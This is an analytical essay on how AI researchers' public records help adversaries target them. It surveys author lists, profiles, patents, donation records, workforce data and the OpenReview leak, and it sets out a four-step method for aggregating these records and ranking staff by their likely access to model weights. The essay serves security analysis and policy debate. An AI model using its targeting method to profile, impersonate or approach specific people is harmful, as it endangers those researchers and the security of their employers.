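# How the public identities of AI researchers help adversaries choose targets

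## Why does it matter who is known to work at an AI developer?

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, is a company or laboratory that trains leading general-purpose AI models. Much of the field came out of universities, and its researchers kept their academic habits when they moved into companies. They sign papers, keep personal websites, speak at conferences and announce new jobs on social media. Outsiders can therefore identify many of the people behind the most capable models, and often learn what they work on. Students, journalists and future employers rely on this public record, which is also available to spies, criminals, violent individuals and recruiters from rival companies.

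### What a developer holds, and who can reach it

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but someone who copies the finished weights, which takes only a file transfer, has the model and can run it without the developer's supervision. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of the papers that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company regards weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Governments also treat the models as sensitive goods. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended all customer access to them until the restrictions ended.

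Distillation is a weaker substitute for theft that involves no employee of the developer. An outsider sends a model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. According to Zhou, Anthropic told investors that third parties have tried to copy its models this way. Distillation produces only an imitation, so an adversary who wants the original must still get past the people and machines that guard it.

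Developers have other secrets. Their training methods, including the data, the recipe and which expensive experiments failed, are partly written down and partly in people's heads, so a competitor can obtain some of them by hiring or questioning the right person. Unreleased models show what a company will sell next. Details of the security systems, such as who can approve an exception to a rule, are of little use by themselves but very useful to someone planning to steal the rest.

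An AI developer needs engineers to load weights onto chips, repair training runs that fail at night and administer the accounts that let others in. An access holder is a person whose account, role or physical presence gives access to weights, training code, research secrets or security systems. A developer can reduce the number of access holders but will always need some. Fame is a poor guide to who they are, since a celebrated scientist may have no direct access to the stored weights while an engineer unknown outside the company does. Even someone who can only enter a meeting room can leave a device there. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that in October 2026 the US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of planting a listening device in a company conference room.

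### How a name can lead to harm

Open-source intelligence is intelligence made from information that anyone may lawfully see or buy. It can be used for targeting, which means choosing a person to approach, impersonate, follow or attack, and preparing to do it. Targeting often leads to social engineering, which is deceiving or persuading someone into giving information or access.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the weights of an unreleased model. It starts by identifying people who work at the developer. Most of them are no use to it, so it judges their access: a salesperson probably cannot reach the weights, and an engineer who runs the training clusters probably can. It then looks for a way to make contact, such as an event the engineer will attend or a former colleague who could introduce them. An officer may approach the engineer while posing as a recruiter or an investor,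 write to the engineer as a colleague, or write to the company's help desk as the engineer. If this works, the service gets a password, a file or a person who will keep supplying both.

Researchers' public identities help an adversary most in the early steps of this chain. Names and affiliations are in the public record, and papers and job titles help a great deal in identifying the few people who would be useful. Events and shared colleagues are often public as well. When the adversary approaches a target, the record supplies only the details that make a lie believable. It contributes almost nothing to the last step, because knowing someone's name does not give access to a storage system.

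A company cannot tell when a stranger is reading its papers to identify and sort its researchers, so the first event anybody could report is the contact itself. Even that is easy to miss, because an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets, according to Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes. It may begin at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. The warning signs he lists are a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep things quiet. O'Neill had executives in mind, but the same signs can appear when the target is junior.

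Some of the later defences work even when nobody has noticed an attack. A help desk can call an employee back on a number it already holds before resetting a password. A developer can require two people to approve any copying of weights, and can cap how much data can leave its facilities. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the alleged bugging at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls limit the damage regardless of how the adversary found the employee.

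How much names matter depends on how good these later defences are, and the evidence suggests they are weak. The Washington Times (2024) reported on interviews that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, held with insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. Gladstone found minimal security, with some people even taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. One security official reportedly dismissed the idea of Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's own had appeared in China, which assumes that a thief would reveal the stolen model. The State Department, which coordinated with Gladstone on the work, said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

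That was in 2024, and developers have hired many security specialists since. But in December 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported that security assessments placed both companies below level 3 on a five-level scale devised by RAND, a US research institute. Level 3 is roughly where a developer can stop organised criminals and its own insiders, and levels 4 and 5 concern attacks by capable states.

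Weak internal controls make it more valuable to keep engineers hard to find, because one deceived engineer can do more damage. But they may also let a capable state break in over the network without needing an engineer, which would make hiding identities less useful. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, mentions a vulnerability test in which testers took 12 hours to reach meeting minutes and pay data through one of Anthropic's third-party systems. An attacker with that access would probably have better information about the staff than any public record could provide.

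### Who uses the information

State intelligence services are the most patient adversaries and want the most, including model weights, methods and, ideally, a source who stays in place for years. They need to know in detail who has access to what, and they look for a reason someone might cooperate, such as debt, a grievance or relatives within the state's reach. Public records are a better guide to access than to motive.

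Criminals want money and are less choosy about their targets. A gang that plans to extort a company or sell its passwords can use almost any employee, as long as it can convincingly impersonate that person or their boss.

A violent person who blames AI developers for a real or imagined harm wants to know who works there and where to find them. Harming an employee takes far fewer steps than gaining access through one, and does not involve the company's computer security. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. Anthropic's spending on its chief executive's protection in 2025 was more than four times his salary. The danger may not have risen as much as the threats, and chief executives cannot be anonymous anyway, but anonymity might make a difference for ordinary researchers, who do not have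 guards.

Recruiters for rival developers want to hire the researchers themselves. Poaching, which means recruiting a rival's employees, is generally lawful, and many researchers are glad to hear from a recruiter. A recruiter can decide whom to approach by reading a paper's contribution statement, which lists the work each author did. Because researchers at AI developers get real job offers from strangers, a fake offer from an adversary attracts little suspicion.

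### How developers have reacted

Developers behave as though the threat is real. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 *Financial Times* investigation based on people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The investigation followed the alleged bugging at OpenAI, charges against a Russian accused of stalking staff at the data company Palantir, and the fall of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of working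 for Chinese intelligence. China denies any espionage.

Ma cites counterintelligence hiring figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Anthropic made nine such hires in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI made nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia made 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The companies were growing quickly, so part of the increase would probably have come without any new worry about spies. Companies like Revelio work largely from online professional profiles and job adverts, and a spy would use much the same material to find counterintelligence staff.

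The job adverts show what kind of work the developers want done. Early in 2024, Huxiu reports, OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. By November 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, who would build cases from system logs, access records, interviews and open-source intelligence. Anthropic was advertising one post to track groups that attack AI laboratories and another, focused inside the company, that involves sensitive interviews. In the advert for the first post, Anthropic ranks itself among the targets that most interest state attackers and advanced criminal groups, though this may be overstated because an advert is partly a sales pitch to candidates. Such teams are concerned with leaks as well as spies, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation.

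On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company must file with the securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. In the filing, as Constantin quotes it, Anthropic says it has already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects to remain one. It also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

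A risk's inclusion in a list of risk factors proves little by itself, because lawyers fill such lists with whatever might go wrong. Anthropic's list takes up about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page document, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence, because Anthropic presents them as something that has happened, and a company that misstates facts in a registration statement risks shareholder lawsuits. But false applicants come in through the hiring process and don't need a list of employees. Public names matter much more for the pressure that outsiders might put on existing staff, which Anthropic describes only as something that could happen.

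### The dispute over names

None of these measures hides who works at an AI developer. A few developers have gone further, including Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that discourages its employees from naming it on LinkedIn. People disagree about whether other developers should do the same.

Hiding researchers' names is different from hiding their research, though the two often go together. A developer can publish a method in full under a company name, or let its researchers be famous while keeping their methods secret. In 2023, according to The Washington Times, Google DeepMind told US lawmakers that it was rethinking how it published its work because of how China might use it, a concern about what the papers contain.

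The case for hiding names is that it hinders an adversary's first steps, identifying a company's staff and sorting them as possible targets. An adversary can do this with little effort, without hurry and without anyone noticing, so making it harder is one of the few things a developer can do before the adversary approaches someone. Hiding names also protects people who never chose to be prominent and whose only public act was to put their name on a paper.

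However, science and careers depend on names being public. Researchers get credit for signed work and use it when they apply for jobs, grants and visas. Readers who find an error want to know whom to ask. Outsiders also need names to find out whether a safety team has lost half its members, or who has moved from a developer to the government office that oversees it. Much of the record is already public, and removing a company's staff page does not remove the names from ten years of published papers.

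Anonymity would probably help most against adversaries who put in little effort, such as a lone stalker or a gang looking for any employee to impersonate. An intelligence service can buy data, break into a supplier or ask someone who already works at the developer. Hiding names might still slow it down, but how much depends on how often such services start with public records. A developer can also gain from hiding its researchers even if no spies are looking for them, because staff whom rivals cannot find are harder to poach and have less bargaining power.

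## Which public records show who works where, and on what?

An AI developer controls only some of the public records that name its researchers. The company writes its own technical reports, but researchers write their own profiles, the law requires some facts to be disclosed, and journalists, data firms and volunteers collect whatever they can find. These records range from evidence that a person once worked somewhere to details of what they are doing this month.

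### What employers publish

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a technical report or a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Many of these documents include a list of names. A name on the list shows that someone worked on the model, and usually that they worked for the developer. The format determines what else a stranger can learn.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2023) sorts OpenAI's staff into dozens of groups by function and gives many of them a title. Twenty-four people appear under "training run babysitting", which means watching a long training run and repairing it when something fails. Other headings cover the scaling of computing clusters, security and privacy engineering, system administration, legal work, press relations, and deciding who should get credit. Many names appear under several headings, so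 a reader can see who worked across teams.

This is about as useful as a public document gets for an adversary trying to identify who has access, but it is more than three years old. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of the leaders it credits, have since founded rival companies, and a role listed in 2023 is weak evidence of what someone can access now.

Google's list for Gemini 2.5 is much longer but much less informative. Edwards (2025), in *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers*, compares its 3,295 names with 1,350 for the first Gemini paper in 2023, 417 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 260 for OpenAI's o1. According to a note at the end of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the contributors include researchers, engineers and operations staff from across Google and are listed in random order, although the initials of the first 43 names spell out a sentence about Gemini. The list gives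 no roles, so readers can't tell the inventor of a training method from someone who helped with one test.

A gang that wants to impersonate any Google employee has thousands to choose from, but a spy looking for the few people who can copy a model's weights needs other sources to find out what each person's role is.

OpenAI has also moved towards plainer lists. *GPT-4o System Card* (Hurst, Lerer and colleagues, 2024) still gave titles to the leaders of areas such as audio and visual perception. A year later, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) listed contributors alphabetically by surname, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, in fourth place. The change may have had nothing to do with security, since an alphabetical list also avoids arguments about who led what and gives recruiters less information.

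Technical reports from 2026 follow no common practice in crediting people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 names a large number of individuals. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists about 75 "core contributors" and many more "contributors", without giving roles for either group. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is in the second list, so the two tiers are a poor guide to seniority. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu use the same two tiers in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026), respectively. The "core" label is some help to a recruiter because it suggests who did more of the work, but it doesn't show what they did.

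Some developers still credit people by function. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a South Korean model, lists people separately under model engineering, data engineering, computing infrastructure, and business and compliance. The infrastructure list is very short, so it reveals more about each person on it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists well over a hundred people under "Research & Engineering", a heading so broad that it barely narrows an adversary's search.

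A few contributor lists also include contact details. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) names 25 core contributors to a Tencent speech recognition system, marks three as project leaders and gives those three people's work email addresses. Scientific papers usually include a contact address so that readers can ask questions, but a stranger can also use it to send a convincing false message directly to a project leader.

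Other lists are harder to use. According to *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), some people on ByteDance's list appear under aliases that they use inside the company. A few names appear twice, and an outsider cannot tell whether these are namesakes or mistakes. An alias makes a person's other records harder to find, but it could also help an impostor, because someone who uses a colleague's internal name sounds like an insider.

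Some developers also mark who has left. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside at least eight people who had left Poolside, the company that made the models. DeepSeek does the same, and it publishes often enough for a reader to follow the changes. At least two people have no asterisk in June's *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) but have one in September's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). This is useful to recruiters and possibly to spies, because former employees still know how things work there but no longer have access or the protection of the company's security team.

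A missing name proves little, because developers differ on who deserves credit. The GPT-4 report thanks every OpenAI employee it does not name, including the recruiters and the finance team. Edwards suggests that Google's list is so long partly because the company includes people generously.

A developer can change the format of its next report, but it cannot recall the old ones. Many reports are on arXiv, a public server for scientific papers, which keeps earlier versions available even after an author withdraws a paper. Other researchers also copy names from the reports they cite. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026), a paper about how models reason over images, reprints many names from OpenAI's GPT-5 card in its reference list, where they would remain even if OpenAI took down its own copy.

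### What researchers publish about themselves

A researcher's personal website typically gives their employer, research interests, past jobs, publications and email address. A profile on a professional networking site such as LinkedIn adds job titles, dates and a location, and may show the person's contacts. Public code repositories show which software someone works on and when. Each change to the code carries a name and an email address, although contributors can use a pseudonym or hide their real address.

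The most up-to-date record is usually a post announcing a new job. It appears within days of the move and often names the team, and colleagues who reply with congratulations identify themselves too.

Researchers' own profiles and websites are more informative than a typical author list because researchers know exactly what they do. They are also less reliable because nobody checks them. People forget to update an old website, describe a minor role as a major one, or claim an employer they never had. Even an accurate profile can mislead about access. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months after they leave, and keeps paying them during that time though they have no active work. Someone in that position could truthfully keep the company on their profile while having no access to its systems.

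The best available count of risky profiles comes from Australia and concerns government secrets, not AI. Mike Burgess, the head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), gave the figures in a lecture on the cost of espionage on 31 July 2025, and Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss confirms multiple defence industry companies targeted by foreign espionage* (2025) quotes them. On one professional networking site, more than 35,000 Australians indicated in their profiles that they had access to sensitive and possibly classified information. About 7,000 mentioned work in the defence sector, including their specific project, their team and the critical technologies involved. Close to 400 said they worked on AUKUS, the defence pact under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines, and including broader references to "submarines" and "nuclear" raises that number above 2,000. Nearly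 2,500 advertised a security clearance, and 1,300 claimed to work in national security.

These groups probably overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once. The largest figure, 35,000, is the least certain because it depends on what ASIO thought a profile "indicated", and some of those people may have less access than their profiles imply. The count of people who state that they have a clearance is more reliable. In November 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) repeated the main figures and Burgess's warning that spies from several countries "routinely and relentlessly trawl professional networking sites".

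The Australian numbers are a poor guide to AI developers. Australian officials with clearances have had years of training in discretion and a formal duty to report suspicious approaches, while AI researchers work in a profession that rewards them for being easy to find. I expect a larger share of AI researchers to describe their work in public, but there is no comparable count to check this against.

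RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the numbers in Australia had fallen since Burgess first raised the problem two years earlier. People may have listened to him, though a change in how ASIO counted could also explain the fall. If they did listen, the fall is slight evidence that warnings work on records of this kind. A researcher can edit a profile, unlike a published paper, in minutes and without asking anyone. However, search engines, archives and data firms may already have copied the old version.

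### What the law makes public

A US patent application must name every inventor of the claimed invention, and the patent office normally publishes it 18 months after the earliest filing date. The published version shows each inventor's name and city of residence, a description of the invention and usually the company that owns it. An applicant can avoid early publication by promising not to seek a patent in other countries that publish applications, but the inventors' names still become public if the office grants the patent. The European Patent Convention, by contrast, lets inventors waive their right to appear in the published documents.

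Patents reliably show who invented what, because a company that gets the inventors wrong may lose the patent. But applications take a long time to appear, and an inventor may have changed jobs by then. Nobody can withdraw the names after publication. A developer can avoid naming its inventors by keeping a method secret instead of patenting it, which many software companies do for other reasons.

Political donation records can also show where someone works. The Federal Election Campaign Act requires US political committees to report the name, mailing address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in a calendar year. For a candidate's own committee, the $200 threshold applies to the whole election cycle. The Federal Election Commission makes these reports public. Donors who give less can still appear in them, because organisations that pass earmarked donations on to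 candidates must report the donor's name and address for smaller sums too, though not the employer.

Donors supply these details themselves. A committee must make "best efforts" to collect them, which includes asking again if a donor leaves out the employer or occupation, but it does not have to verify the answers. Entries may therefore be missing, vague or out of date. Foreign citizens without permanent residence cannot legally donate to US campaigns, so the records also miss the many researchers at AI developers who are on temporary visas.

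An adversary can get a hint about a donor's politics from even a patchy donation record, but not from an author list. The adversary could use that hint to choose a cover story or to decide whom to resent. The law forbids using donors' details for commercial purposes or to ask them for money, which might deter a data broker but won't deter a foreign intelligence service. Donors cannot remove themselves from the record afterwards, so the only sure way to stay out of it is not to donate.

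### What outsiders compile

Workforce-data firms such as Revelio Labs sell career histories to investors and recruiters. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes a 2025 study of such data by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one. SignalFire also found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired over the previous two years were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

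I would not read too much into the ratios. Anthropic was small and growing quickly, so it had many jobs to fill and few people who could leave. Some moves also appear on profiles late. Murati had reportedly hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her start-up in February 2025, and people who join an unannounced company have good reason to leave it off their profiles.

The study matters here mainly because calculating how many engineers moved between two companies requires dated career histories for a large number of people. SignalFire's published figures don't identify anyone, but anyone with access to the underlying records could look up the individuals. Researchers can correct their own profiles, but they may not know which firms hold an older copy.

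Journalists follow the best-known people much more closely. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* listed recent moves, including Noam Shazeer's from Google to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper's from Google to Anthropic. It also said that a co-founder of Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, had announced she was leaving. Within days, another outlet reported that she was rejoining OpenAI and which research topic she would work on. Such reports are current and usually accurate about the employer, but they cover people who are already famous, who are often not the ones with access. Axios includes ordinary staff in one total, more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI, but doesn't name them.

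Public directories include ordinary researchers. One such directory, LLMpeople, is compiled from model reports and personal homepages. Its page *Harvard University* lists four researchers who studied there, each with an employer label and a short biography. Only one label clearly matches its biography. Two name a different company from the current employer given in the biography, and for the fourth researcher the compilers write that the current employer is unclear. This is probably because the labels come from reports the researchers signed, and the biographies from homepages they updated later.

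Four entries are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole directory, but they show a problem that any such collection will have. A compiler who combines an old author list with a new homepage gets two answers about where someone works and has to decide which is current. Careful compilers can do better, as researchers at the Hoover Institution did when they studied the careers of DeepSeek's authors. An adversary can also tolerate mistakes, since approaching a former employee by accident does the adversary little harm.

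A researcher can ask a directory's operator to remove an entry, and a well-meaning operator may agree, but anyone can build another directory from the same reports.

### What leaks

Some useful records are meant to be confidential but become public by mistake. Most large AI conferences use peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before the conference accepts it, and many run it on a website called OpenReview. Reviewers normally stay anonymous so that they can criticise a paper without fearing its authors, but OpenReview has to keep a record of who they are.

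On 27 November 2025 ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, learned that a fault in OpenReview was exposing the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a group of papers. OpenReview fixed the fault about an hour later. By then someone had copied details for more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's papers, and the data was circulating online. ICLR also received reports that people may have known about the fault since 11 November.

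Soon afterwards, one person posted public comments on 600 papers to identify their reviewers. ICLR found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers froze the discussions, reset the reviews to an earlier state and gave every paper a new area chair. They had all the public copies they knew of taken offline by 1 December, but this did not remove private copies.

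*Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, from the large AI conference NeurIPS, says the incident exposed reviewers at many conferences in the field, not only ICLR. ACL, an association for research on language and computing, threatened to reject the papers of anyone who used the data and ban them for several years. These penalties are serious for a researcher who wants to publish, but they don't affect outsiders.

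The leak probably affected some researchers at AI developers, since many of them submit and review papers. It was not aimed at developers, though, and ICLR counted papers, not the employers of the people exposed. The leak added links between reviewers and subjects to the public record. Conferences try to send papers to people who understand them, so the papers someone reviews are a rough guide to their expertise, even if their employer lets them publish nothing. The leak is also a rare case in which strangers obtained hidden names and began to threaten and bribe people within a few weeks at most, whereas most of the other sources leave no such trail.

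The table compares the sources. The last column matters most to a developer that is deciding what to hide.

| Source | What it reveals | How fresh and reliable it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author lists and contribution statements | Name and employer, and sometimes role, team, email address or departure | Accurate around the release date, then increasingly out of date | The developer chooses the format, but cannot recall published copies |
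| Personal sites and professional profiles | Employer, job title, career history, location and contact details | Anything from current to years old, and unchecked | The researcher, except for copies |
| Code repositories | Software someone works on, dates, and sometimes an email address | Precise dates, but the employer may be unclear | The contributor and the project's owner, except for copies |
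| Job announcements | New employer and often the team | Within days of the move | The researcher, until others repeat the news |
| Patents | Name, city, invention and usually the company | Reliable, but usually at least 18 months behind | Nobody after publication |
| US political donation records | Name, address, employer, occupation and recipient | Regularly updated, but donors describe their own jobs | Nobody after the committee reports the donation |
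| Workforce data | Career histories and moves between companies | Broad, but late and dependent on profiles | The data firm |
| Press reports | Moves by well-known people, sometimes with their new topic | Often within days, and usually accurate | The news outlet |
| Public directories | Employer, biography and education | Often a mixture of old and new information | The operator |
| Leaked review records | Names behind anonymous papers and reviews | Accurate when copied | Nobody after the leak |

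## How do scattered records become a map of access?

No public record lists the people who can copy a developer's model weights, so an adversary has to build that list from author lists, profiles, job announcements and similar sources. Security specialists use the term "aggregation" for combining individually harmless records into something sensitive.

An adversary aggregates the records in four steps. They list people who work at the developer, link the records that belong to each person, infer each person's role and seniority, and rank the people by how likely they are to have access. A mistake in an early step carries through to the ranking.

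These steps correspond loosely to categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Listing and linking people fall under *Gather Victim Identity Information* (2020), which covers employees' names, email addresses and login details. Inferring roles falls under *Gather Victim Org Information*, which covers departments and the responsibilities of key employees. Ranking people falls under a narrower entry in that category, on identifying roles, which extends to "what data/resources they have access to". The catalogue gives real cases for each category. In one, Operation Wocao, attackers chose people by their roles and privileges.

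*Detection of Identify Roles* (2025) notes that adversaries may do much of this research where defenders can't see it. MITRE therefore offers defenders little help beyond advising them to limit what outsiders can find.

The best public example of the early steps is a policy study, Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). It traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers to learn where China's AI researchers train and whether the United States can keep those who come. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), a short version for policymakers, called for new investment in attracting talent. The Hoover Institution (2026) published an update in June. None of these publications estimates who had access to anything, but an adversary could begin the same way.

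### Listing the people

The 2025 study covered 223 authors across five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and January 2025. The update covered 356 authors across seven papers, despite using a stricter inclusion rule.

Even copying names from a paper takes some judgement. Zegart and Johnston found nine people who were named in either DeepSeek's R1 paper or its arXiv author list, but not both. DeepSeek's first paper also named 53 people from the company's business, compliance, data annotation and design teams without listing them as authors. Forty of them were listed as authors on later papers, so anyone relying on the first paper's author list would have missed them.

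Those 40 people eventually showed up, but some people with access never will. An engineer who administers accounts, or a technician who repairs servers, may work at a developer for years without co-authoring a paper. Author lists can also include interns and university collaborators who were never employees. An adversary's starting list therefore has both omissions and extra names, and the people missing from it may have the most useful access.

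### Linking records about the same person

Record linkage means deciding that entries in different sources refer to the same person. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a free research catalogue run by a non-profit, which gives each researcher a profile with publications, citations and past institutions. They found profiles for 211 of the 223 authors and institutions for 201, or 90%. In the update, the share of authors with known institutions fell to 76% (271 of 356), possibly because the newcomers had published less. In 2025, the ten people who had a profile but no institution averaged fewer than five publications.

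Common names are the main difficulty in matching records to the right person. dblp, a catalogue of computer science papers, numbers researchers who share a name, and for one common Chinese name the numbers reach at least 155. Chinese names written with different characters often look identical in Latin letters. DeepSeek's lists make matching harder still because they give some people only as initials. In the September 2026 report on V4.1-Flash by Xu and colleagues, three entries shorten even the surname, and three full names appear twice. A few full names also appear twice on ByteDance's list.

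A catalogue can split one person into several profiles or merge several people into one. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, looked for both errors. Of 900 scholars in China, 87 had more than one OpenAlex profile and 72 had none; of 900 in the United States, the figures were 54 and 108. They counted merged people in Clarivate, a commercial database, where 40 identifiers in the Chinese sample, five in the American and 171 in the European each covered more than one person, so the problem is not limited to Chinese names.

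These rates may not apply to AI researchers, who publish mostly at conferences, because Zhao and Chen studied journal authors. They also used a language model to build their reference data, which may contain errors. But users were still finding merged profiles in OpenAlex in May 2026. In *Significant errors in author information*, Augustyn (2026) described a profile that combined one researcher's paper on metal alloys with somebody else's biomedical research.

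The DeepSeek study shows signs of the same problem. Its list of American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors includes a children's hospital, a fuel cell company, the copyright organisation Creative Commons, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. The study also describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States. But he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University, according to a company profile by Exovera (2025), a US research firm, and he built his career in Chinese finance. Some of the odd affiliations may be real, but OpenAlex had probably confused a few of these authors with other people of the same name.

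A merged profile has more institutions, countries and citations than any of the people in it, so it looks like that of a well-travelled and accomplished researcher. In the update, the 80 authors with an American affiliation were the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations. Some of this difference may be real, since studying abroad is competitive, but merged profiles would produce the same pattern. Merging is less likely to explain the finding that more than half of the authors had only ever worked or studied in China (111 of 201 in 2025, and 145 of 271 in 2026), because it tends to add foreign institutions, although splitting can remove them.

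An adversary can tolerate a higher error rate than a researcher can. Researchers who want statistics on 356 people need most of the profiles to be right, while an adversary can pick ten promising names and check those by hand or with an AI system.

### Inferring role and seniority

Zegart and Johnston identified the centre of DeepSeek's team by counting how many of the five papers each person had signed. Thirty-one people, 14% of the total, had signed all five, while 50 had signed four, 64 three, 55 two and 22 only one. Zegart and Johnston call the 31 the "Key Team" and print their names. This count doesn't depend on OpenAlex, so the linkage errors above hardly affect it.

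DeepSeek's own labels partly confirm the result. Its June 2024 paper on a coding model listed four "core contributors". All four were also among R1's 18 core contributors and had signed every paper.

The group has also been stable. The V4 report by Xu and colleagues lists 30 of the 31 names, three of them marked as having left, and 27 are still on the September list. Someone who had identified the core team from papers published up to January 2025 would have had a mostly current list 20 months later.

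According to the update, 31 people signed all seven papers and the Key Team held steady in size. By the V4 list on arXiv, these can't be the same 31 people as before, because one of them is missing. Nobody new could have taken that place, since anyone who signed all seven papers had also signed the earlier ones. The Hoover Institution may have used another version of the list, or matched somebody it had missed the first time. One person makes little difference to a study of talent, but the discrepancy shows how hard it is to keep even a short list of names accurate.

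Repeated authorship shows that someone has stayed, but it is weaker evidence of what they do. Liang is one of the 31, and a chief executive can sign every paper without using a training system. Researchers also have a habit of crediting people, often senior ones, who did little of the work, which is called honorary authorship. Two others among the 31 were listed under "Research & Engineering" in the V4 report and under "Business & Compliance" in September. At least four people outside the core made the same move between the two lists. They may have changed jobs, or DeepSeek may have reclassified them.

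The order of names on a paper sometimes shows who did most of the work, because in many fields that person is listed first. Alphabetical lists, such as DeepSeek's, remove this clue. Other developers state rank outright. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Chinese coding model, lists eight core contributors and a six-person "Leadership and Senior Advisory Committee". However, neither rank nor fame reliably shows who has access.

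Combining sources can quickly produce a chart of who does what. Exovera's profile of DeepSeek is dated 31 January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. It includes a diagram of DeepSeek's "core personnel" that identifies at least one person as an engineer for training and inference infrastructure. Such a diagram is much closer to what a spy needs than a count of papers.

### Ranking by likely access

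Job titles are a poor guide to permissions. Several AI developers call most of their technical employees "member of technical staff", whether they write training code, study model behaviour or run the computing clusters. Two people with the same title may have very different permissions, and an administrator can change those permissions quickly without leaving a public record.

Attackers can get around this by searching private email to find out who has access. *Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Reconnaissance Techniques* (Roy, Sharmin and colleagues, 2021) describes two cases involving the group that stole $81 million from Bangladesh Bank. Public information helped the group choose whom to attack first, and in one case it sent LinkedIn invitations to employees whom it later attacked. In the other, it targeted a manager's mailbox to learn which employees had access to the servers for SWIFT,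 the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. Roy and colleagues add that attackers learn more once they are inside a network, but defenders are less likely to notice research done from outside.

Without inside information, an adversary has to work with probabilities. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 3,000 staff, 60 of whom (2%) are access holders. Suppose also that 80% of the access holders have some public sign of infrastructure work, such as a heading in a contributor list or a line in a profile, and that 5% of the other staff have the same sign, because some people with similar jobs have no access to anything important.

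An adversary who collects every name with the sign gets 48 of the 60 access holders (80%) and 147 of the other 2,940 employees (5%). About 25% of the 195 people on this shortlist are access holders, which is about 12 times the 2% rate among all employees.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence. It divides the probability of being an access holder with the sign by the probability of having the sign at all:

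(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.25

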